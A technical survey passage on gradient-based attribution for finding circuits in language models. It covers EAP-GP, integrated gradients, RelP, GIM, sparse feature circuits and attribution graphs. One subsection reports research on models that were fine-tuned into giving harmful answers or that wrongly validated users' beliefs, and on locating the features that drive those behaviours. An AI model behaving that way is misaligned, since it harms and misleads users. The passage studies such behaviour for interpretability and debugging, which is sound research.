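The paper's headline gain of up to 17.7% comes from indirect objects with 2.5% of edges, where EAP-GP beats EAP-IG by about 0.18. With 1.9% of edges, the two methods are tied. The gains on subject–verb agreement and categories are more consistent across circuit sizes. For greater-than with 2.5% of edges, EAP-GP is ahead of EAP-IG in one of the paper's tables (0.998 versus 0.976) and slightly behind in another (0.990 versus 0.995). In GPT-2 XL, the methods are within 0.03 of each other on indirect objects, while EAP-GP leads by up to 0.14 on categories.

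Saturation may not fully explain these gains. A flat stretch of the path adds nothing to the total change, so a slope of zero is correct there. An average over only five points may still be inaccurate, but then more points should help, and Hanna and colleagues found little benefit from using up to 50 on tasks including indirect objects. EAP-GP also loses the guarantee of completeness, because its steps may not reach the corrupted prompt and its score multiplies the average slope by a change that the path may not follow.

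Every step has length 1, so adding steps lengthens the path without making it finer. Twenty steps cover four times the distance of five. This may be why faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps, though they attribute the fall to unstable gradients near the corrupted end and to the selection of harmful edges.

On the indirect-object task, EAP took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and EAP-GP 232.5. *CircuitKIT* estimates that EAP-GP needs only about twice the computation of EAP-IG for the same number of steps. This is expected, because EAP-GP runs an extra forward and backward pass at each step to find the path. The rest of the difference in running time may come from the implementation. The toolkit recommends EAP-IG as the default.

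### What completeness does not give

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but gives little information about how the output responds to any one feature. Suppose a model has a single input feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The feature's integrated-gradients score is $F(1) - F(0)$, whatever $F$ does in between. The score is therefore zero if $F$ is equal at 0 and 1, even if $F$ is rising steeply at 1. It is positive if $F$ is higher at 1 than at 0, even if $F$ is flat around 1 and small changes to the feature have no effect.

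Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualifies, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.
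- The question is about how the output responds when a feature varies within some range around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, the class contains a model that has both. The score alone therefore doesn't guarantee better than random guessing about, for instance, whether raising the feature raises the output. The plain gradient is reliable for such questions if the range is small enough.

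This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might not show it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images. The theorem limits what a user can infer from integrated gradients' scores, even though the method satisfies completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a different claim when it summarises the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

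The theorem does not apply directly to circuits. It concerns input features and changes within a limited range, while a patch moves a component all the way to its value on the other prompt. If only that component moves, completeness guarantees that its score equals the effect of patching it. EAP-IG moves everything and isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the two-head example shows a similar ambiguity, because the same scores fit networks in which corrupting one head produces none, half or all of the total effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly, which for a head or an edge means patching it.

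## Changing the rules of the backward pass

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by a signal from the backward pass. This signal is normally the gradient, but it doesn't have to be. If a type of layer makes gradients misleading, researchers can keep the multiplication and replace that layer's derivative with another rule. Nanda suggested one such change, treating the length in layer normalisation as a constant. Relevance patching (RelP) and Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) change the rules for several layer types at once. Both still use a single backward pass, so they take about as much compute as attribution patching.

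### Relevance propagation and conservation

Most of the replacement rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers. LRP takes the value of the output, or of a metric computed from it, and treats it as a quantity called relevance. Working backward, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and enters neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its relevance is

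$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2, they contribute 6 and −2, and the neuron's output is 4. If the neuron has a relevance of 10, the first input receives 6/4 of it, which is 15, and the second receives −2/4, which is −5. These add up to 10, as required by the conservation principle, which keeps the total relevance the same from one layer to the next. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this principle to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it. If every layer conserves relevance, the scores of the input features add up to the output, as they do with integrated gradients.

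In practice, some relevance is lost. If the neuron also has a bias of 1, its output is 5, and the shares become 12, −4 and 2 for the bias. The bias has no inputs to pass its share to, so that share is lost. *Playing the network backward* (2026) therefore describes relevance as conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb. A stabiliser is a small number added to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Without one, contributions of 6 and −5.9 would split a relevance of 10 into shares of 600 and −590. Adding a stabiliser of 0.1 halves both shares, so half of the relevance is lost. LRP users call this the ε-rule. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions.

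LRP is linked to gradients through the propagation coefficient $\rho_i = R_i / a_i$, which is the relevance per unit of activation. In the first example, the coefficients of the inputs are 15/2 = 7.5 and −5/1 = −5. The neuron's coefficient is 10/4 = 2.5, and multiplying it by the weights 3 and −2 gives the same two numbers. The chain rule would compute the inputs' slopes in the same way if the neuron's slope were 2.5. So without a stabiliser or extra weight for positive contributions, LRP treats linear layers exactly as ordinary backpropagation does and differs from it only at the non-linear steps.

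### RelP's rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put the propagation coefficient in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

$$\hat c = (a' - a)\cdot \rho$$

As before, $a$ is the activation on the prompt being run and $a'$ is the activation on the other prompt. The method needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. The table gives the rule for each type of layer.

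| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the factor that rescales the activations as a constant |
| Activation function | Treat the output as the input times a constant factor |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary derivative (the ε-rule and γ-rule are alternatives) |
| Multiplicative gate | Give each of the two factors half of the relevance |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |

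GELU, the function used in GPT-2's MLP layers, illustrates the rule for activation functions. It multiplies its input $x$ by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. At $x = -1$ the factor is 0.159, so the output is −0.159, and the slope is −0.083. Setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.159. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.083, which has the wrong sign, while treating the factor as constant predicts the rise exactly.

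The gate rule applies to newer models, whose MLP layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the same input. The ordinary gradient credits each number with the full product, so it counts the product twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments. For GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only at normalisation layers and activation functions. The attention rule would have been risky for finding circuits because it holds the attention weights constant. Relevance then flows only through the values, so a component that changes where a later head attends receives no relevance for that effect. The S-inhibition heads, which act on the name movers' queries, would lose most of their score.

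### How closely RelP matches patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The two names swapped roles between the prompts in each pair, and the metric was the logit difference. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, summing the products over each activation's entries. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the effects measured by activation patching. AtP stands for attribution patching.

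| Model | MLP: AtP | RelP | Attention: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
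| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

For attention outputs, the plain estimate is good in six of the eight models. RelP improves on it there by at most about 0.03, and in GPT-2 small it does slightly worse. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the plain estimate is useless, while RelP's is very good. For the residual stream, RelP improves the estimate in every model.

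A few extreme values can have a large effect on a Pearson correlation. Nanda had found good agreement for every MLP layer of GPT-2 small except the first, so that layer may be much of the reason the correlation was only 0.195. Correcting the estimates for that layer is an improvement, but it doesn't mean that the plain estimates were wrong for the other eleven. The correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose estimates are all three times too large could still have a correlation of 1. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations are 0.55 to 0.62, so a straight-line fit to its scores explains less than 40% of the variation in the measured effects.

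The biggest gains are also for MLP layers and the residual stream, which are few enough to patch directly. A circuit search relies more on scores for heads, neurons and features, which this comparison doesn't test.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on learned features by searching for subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. They chose the circuits with 300 examples and evaluated them on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which needs many more passes. When they built circuits from neurons instead, RelP's were somewhat more faithful. Later work has also used RelP to score neurons.

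The closest evidence for single heads comes from a related method. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) pass the output vector of the predicted token backward through a network with frozen activations, without a contrasting prompt. Unlike RelP's attention rule, their method also follows the routes through queries and keys. They compared its scores with exact patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect-object prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70% of their heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

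Their method explains the logit of one token instead of the difference between two tokens' logits. Jantsch and colleagues point out that it therefore misses suppressive heads such as the negative name movers. RelP avoids this problem by using the logit difference.

### Attention self-repair

RelP is designed to predict the effect of a patch more accurately. GIM is based on the concern that patching one thing at a time can itself be misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this problem attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It resembles the compensation by backup heads, but it happens inside a single head.

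Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two hold the same information and each have a value of 1, while the third has a value of 0, so the head's output is 0.98. Making the first position's matching score extremely low removes it. The weights must still add up to 1, so the softmax, which turns scores into weights, moves nearly all the lost attention to the second position, and the output falls only to 0.96. Removing only the second position has the same effect. Removing both reduces the output to 0, so together they supply the whole output, even though each looks unimportant when removed alone.

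The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $A_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, $u_j$ the matching score behind it, and $g_j$ the slope of the metric $m$ with respect to $A_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j} = A_j \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one score takes attention from all the other positions, so the gradient with respect to a score depends only on how the slopes $g$ differ between positions. If the metric is the head's output, these slopes are 1, 1 and 0. For the first position the formula gives 0.49 × (0.49 × 0 + 0.02 × 1), or about 0.01, even though the slope with respect to the attention weight is 1. Edin and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient approaches zero when the positions that receive non-negligible attention contribute equally. The queries and keys that produce the scores, and the earlier components that act through them, then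 receive almost no credit.

This differs from saturation, where the gradient mispredicts the patch's effect. Here the gradient correctly predicts that changing one score would have little effect, so a more accurate estimate for that single patch wouldn't help.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes at those positions were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they identified, removing the two largest scores together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

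### GIM's three changes

GIM uses the EAP formula for edges, but changes the backward pass in three ways.

**A higher softmax temperature.** Temperature controls how evenly the softmax spreads attention. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the weights with a temperature of 2 instead of 1, which makes them more even. In the example they become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula then gives 0.042 for the first position, four times the original value. This is still far below 1, and the increase comes from giving more weight to a position that the model almost ignores. The higher temperature also improves the estimate for saturated attention. For the earlier weight with a gap of 8, it raises the predicted fall from 0.005 to 0.28, compared with a true fall of 0.999.

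RelP uses **frozen normalisation**, which Edin and colleagues see as another correction for self-repair. Removing a component usually reduces the residual stream's norm, and normalisation then amplifies whatever remains.

**Halving at products.** Suppose a number $X = 3$ is multiplied by 4 to form a query and by 5 to form a key. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero reduces the product by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the estimated reduction is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual one. GIM corrects for this by dividing the gradient by 2 where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and at the gates of MLP layers.

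Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the last change is crude. If one head's output affects a later query but not the key, the query-key product is linear in that output, so the ordinary gradient is exact and GIM's estimate is half the true effect.

They tested the changes separately on a different task, which was to score the tokens of a prompt. They used five models and six datasets, including fact checking and sentiment classification. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output from removing the highest-scoring tokens first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall from removing the lowest-scoring tokens first, so lower is better. The table shows averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

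| Changes to the backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Frozen normalisation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Halving | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Temperature and frozen normalisation | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Temperature and halving | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Frozen normalisation and halving | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Freezing normalisation does little by itself, but combined with halving it produces almost the whole improvement. The higher temperature, the only new change of the three and the one aimed at attention self-repair, adds very little on average, and its effect varies. Leaving it out raised the sufficiency score for the larger Qwen model on hate speech from 0.51 to 0.91, but improved both scores for the smaller Qwen model on the same data.

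Edin and colleagues tested tokens because that takes less computation, and they expect the findings to carry over to circuits because the gradients are the same. This is least certain for halving, because removing a token changes everything computed from it, including both sides of many products, while removing an edge into a head's query changes only one side. GIM did well on a circuit benchmark with all its changes combined, but that result doesn't show which change was responsible.

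### When the signal is no longer a derivative

An ordinary first-order estimate comes with a guarantee from Taylor's theorem. Its error is at most half the largest curvature along the way times the square of the change, so the estimate becomes arbitrarily accurate for small changes. A modified backward pass does not compute the derivative of the model, and the guarantee no longer applies. The query–key product from the example, $20X^2$, shows the difference when $X$ starts at 3:

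| New value of $X$ | True fall | Gradient estimate | Estimate with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 1.5 | 135 | 180 | 90 |
| 2.9 | 11.8 | 12 | 6 |

Halving is exact when the comparison is with zero, as far off as not halving when the change is halfway to zero, and wrong by about half for a small change. RelP's rule for activation functions behaves similarly. It correctly predicts the effect of moving a GELU input from −1 to 0, but for a move from −1 to −0.9 it predicts a rise, while the output actually falls slightly. Both rules are designed to explain the whole activation relative to zero, but RelP and GIM multiply the result by the difference in activation between two prompts, which may be a very different comparison.

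Averaging over more steps doesn't fix this. As $X$ moves from 3 to 1.5, the estimate from ordinary gradients averaged along the path converges to the true fall of 135, but with halving at every step it converges to 67.5.

Conservation can't replace the guarantee either. Like completeness, it fixes the total of the scores but not how to divide it. Sarpong and Commey note that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. This can happen when the γ-rule favours a positive route over the negative route that cancels it. Conservation also isn't necessary for a useful ranking. Jantsch and colleagues report that their method loses about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, which would add up to roughly half over 32 layers, yet it ranked the important heads well.

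Rezaei Jafari and colleagues defend the replacement rules by arguing that gradients in large networks are noisy and that analyses of particular layers show where the gradients go wrong. Their main evidence is that the resulting scores agree with patching. Edin and colleagues reply that the right target depends on the causal question. It is the joint effect if changing an early component would alter several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect otherwise. Their method, GIM, assumes that a change always affects all of these scores, an assumption they call naive. They also say that they found the temperature rule by trial and that a deeper theory of why the changes work is still missing.

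Losing the guarantee matters less for large patches, because the bound depends on the largest curvature along the path, which is harder to find than the patch's actual effect. Even with ordinary gradients, Zhang and Wang found errors above 50% on the most important heads. A rule without a guarantee can easily be more accurate than that, but its success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another, as RelP's results for Qwen2-7B show.

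There are also many rules to choose from. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses one rule near the output, another in the middle and a third near the input, while *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries both one rule throughout and mixtures of rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) adopts LRP because it did best when the researchers masked genes in order of their scores. Jantsch and colleagues have to choose how much of the signal to send through values rather than through queries, keys and gates. They settled on sending 50% through values, although their method worked best with 50–70% for scoring tokens and about 20% for scoring components.

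With this much freedom, a researcher can tune the rules to a test without making them more accurate elsewhere. Edin and colleagues chose their temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets they reported results for, and the best temperature was different for other models and datasets. It is safer to fix the rules first and then check the scores by patching a random sample of components in the model under study. For RelP, this means patching components one at a time. GIM's scores are meant to reflect joint effects, so checking them requires removing several interacting parts together.

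## Scoring neurons and learned features

Checking gradient scores by patching is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but much less so for neurons and learned features, which are far more numerous. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, and some researchers use millions of learned features to describe a model. At that scale, researchers use the gradient score to choose which components to look at, and can check only a small selection of them by patching.

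Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

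Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training penalises reconstruction error and active features, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features only describe an activation.

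### Features as components of a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs for the six-layer model Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, one for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The 19 SAEs have 32,768 features each, or more than 620,000 in total. Only about 1,900 are active on a typical token, and patching a feature that is zero on both prompts changes nothing. But patching every active feature separately would still take nearly three million runs for 300 pairs of five-token prompts.

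The gradient scores follow from the sum above. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $x$, then by the chain rule the slope for feature $i$ is $g \cdot v_i$. The attribution-patching scores for the feature and for the error term are

$$(f_i^{\text{corr}} - f_i^{\text{clean}})\,(g\cdot v_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\cdot(\epsilon^{\text{corr}} - \epsilon^{\text{clean}})$$

The scores of the features and the error add up to the score of the whole activation. Suppose the gradient is $g = (2, -1)$ and there are two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their slopes are 2 and 0.4. If corrupting the prompt lowers the first feature by 2, raises the second by 1 and changes the error by $(0.1, 0.3)$, the scores are −4, +0.4 and −0.1, which total −3.7. The activation changes by $(-1.3, 1.1)$, so its score is also −3.7.

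Software would normally compute the error by subtracting the reconstruction from $x$. Raising a feature would then lower the error by the same amount, so every feature would have a gradient of zero. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

They also keep the error terms as components of the circuit. The errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and without them the decomposed model would not compute the same thing as the original. An error term has no interpretation, but its score shows how much of the behaviour depends on what the dictionary fails to capture at that point.

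On 30 prompts, plain attribution patching predicted the effects of patching features and errors well, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated them. Nanda had found it inaccurate in the same places in GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which largely fixed the problem. They score an edge by multiplying the earlier feature's change, the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of the metric with respect to the later one. For edges between successive states of the residual stream, they subtract the influence that passes through the attention and MLP layers in between, since other edges already account for it.

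### What ablation showed

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in four sentence forms, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model has to continue with "does" and not "do". When they set everything outside the circuit to its average, fewer than 100 features and error terms were enough for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. When they instead ablated parts of the circuit, removing only a few features and error terms destroyed the behaviour, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

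The comparison somewhat favors the features. Each error term counts as one component even though it is a whole vector, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance. The measurements also left the first two layers intact, because early features respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause was small enough to read, with 86 components, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. In their account, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and attention carries this information about the subject to the end of the clause, where other features promote the matching verb form. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The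 secretaries near the cars"), which suggests that the model handles the two constructions similarly.

They then used the scores to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it could succeed by detecting gender. No contrasting prompts were available, so they scored features against a baseline of zero. The resulting circuit had 67 features. They inspected each one by hand and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. They call this procedure SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). The table shows accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in both professions. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50%, because a classifier that ignores gender would predict it only at chance.

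| Classifier | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

This is a stronger test than faithfulness because people chose the features without balanced labels. But the task may have been too easy to show that learned features are necessary. Many of the features just detect gendered names and pronouns, and a later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that removing the bias on this dataset doesn't require SAEs.

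As with heads, the highest-scoring features may not form the best set. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* therefore optimises masks over all the features together instead of ranking them. It reports that the resulting circuits are smaller than those found by thresholding integrated gradients and recover more of the logit difference.

### Features behind misaligned completions

Feature scores can be useful without a circuit. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for features that cause a model to give harmful answers. Their first test model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects too. Because it answered some prompts acceptably only some of the time, the OpenAI researchers could collect 35 pairs, each with a good and a bad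 answer to the same prompt.

Their SAEs typically have two million features, too many to ablate individually. They instead estimate how the loss on a completion would change if a feature's contribution at prompt token $t$ took its average value:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation in a middle layer, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the model gives the completion a low probability, so a positive score means the feature makes the completion more likely. They average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good completion from the score for the bad one, and average the differences over all pairs.

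Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. Subtracting the scores is therefore equivalent to using a single metric, the difference between the two completions' log probabilities. As with a logit difference, features that make both completions more likely by the same amount cancel out. The formula also skips the step that determines whether a feature is active, so a feature that the SAE would set to zero can still receive a score.

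Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked the 100 highest-scoring features by steering with each one, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model writes new answers. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they also steered with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by activation difference could reduce bad behaviour in the misaligned model or produce it in the aligned one, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second test with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have.

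The same feature scored highest in both tests. It is most active on emotional political argument, and steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive and inflammatory. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature in either group of 100.

The score estimates the effect on an existing completion of returning the feature to its average. Steering is a somewhat different intervention. Adding the feature to an aligned model shows that it can produce bad behaviour there, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a completion from those that did. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it caused the completion, but they did not compare the scores with measured ablation effects. Their results support using the score to choose features for steering, but they don't show how accurate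 its estimates are.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE leaves the MLP layers in place, so one feature's influence on a later one may pass through non-linear steps, and the gradient between them is accurate only for small changes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) remove this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

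The replacement is imperfect. With the largest transcoder in place of the MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.) To study one prompt, the Anthropic researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features.
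2. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces all the original activations and logits exactly. An attribution graph shows its active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs as nodes, and the direct effects between them as edges. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

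$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to it, leaving out routes through other features. This is activation × gradient, with a baseline of zero. Since every step along a direct route is now linear, the slope is the same for a change of any size, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

Suppose three edges of 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4 give a feature an input of 2.0. Removing the first source, with the others unchanged, lowers the input to exactly 0.5. The feature's activation can change by a different amount, because these features pass on their input only when it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the activation would fall from 2.0 to 0. The edge weights are therefore exact for the direct effect on a feature's input in the local replacement model, but not for effects that pass through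 several features or for effects in the original model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To select the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is an entry of

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

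Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%. Because the influence score ignores signs, a node with two strong but opposing routes to the output still counts as influential, although removing it might change the output little.

### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention weights makes the direct effects linear, but the graph then does not show why a head attends where it does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". They found that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

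Error terms are another gap in the graphs, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a behaviour may depend on those features being suppressed. Finding them usually requires a second prompt on which they are active.

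Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing groups of related features in the original model. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The equivalent change to the features for the final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

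More systematic tests gave mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. The researchers also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they differed more in later layers, especially in size.

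The tests on particular prompts were also fairly lenient. The experimenters held attention patterns fixed during these interventions, as the graphs do, so the tests could not detect effects that work by changing attention. They also generally chose the range of layers where an intervention had the greatest effect. The results are stronger evidence for the broad outline of a pathway than for the weight of any particular edge.

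Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates such graphs for popular open models. Training the transcoders still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

### Circuits of neurons

Neurons need no such training and leave no error term, and the evidence that they make poor circuits is weaker than it looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations, applying a non-linear function to each separately, and then a matrix mixes them into the layer's output. For MLP layers, Marks and colleagues used the entries of that output as neurons. A single active neuron's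 effect is one number before the matrix but may be spread over thousands after it.

Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement tests in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 prompt pairs for each sentence form to choose circuits and 40 others to evaluate them. With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, removed most of the difference in size between neuron and SAE circuits. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

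The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two components. It also covers only the MLP layers, so the circuit does not show which attention heads carry the subject's number to the verb. The main comparison used one published collection of SAEs, so it does not show that neurons are as sparse as any possible set of learned features. RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream, so changing the score helped neurons more than features. Additional tests in two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

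Arora and colleagues treat attention weights as constants in their version of RelP, so its scores, like attribution graphs, miss a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. But they ran the faithfulness tests on the original model, which includes these effects, so the good results suggest that leaving them out of the scores did little harm on this task.

Unpaired scores use a baseline of zero instead of a contrasting prompt. With these scores, neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The evaluation still needed a contrasting answer, because it used the difference between the right and wrong verb forms.

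Finding the connections between important neurons is harder than finding the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 edges per example. The best method blocked gradients through the MLP layers between each pair of neurons, so that each edge represented a direct effect. It reached more than 80% faithfulness but needed about 100,000 edges to do so, far too many for a person to read.

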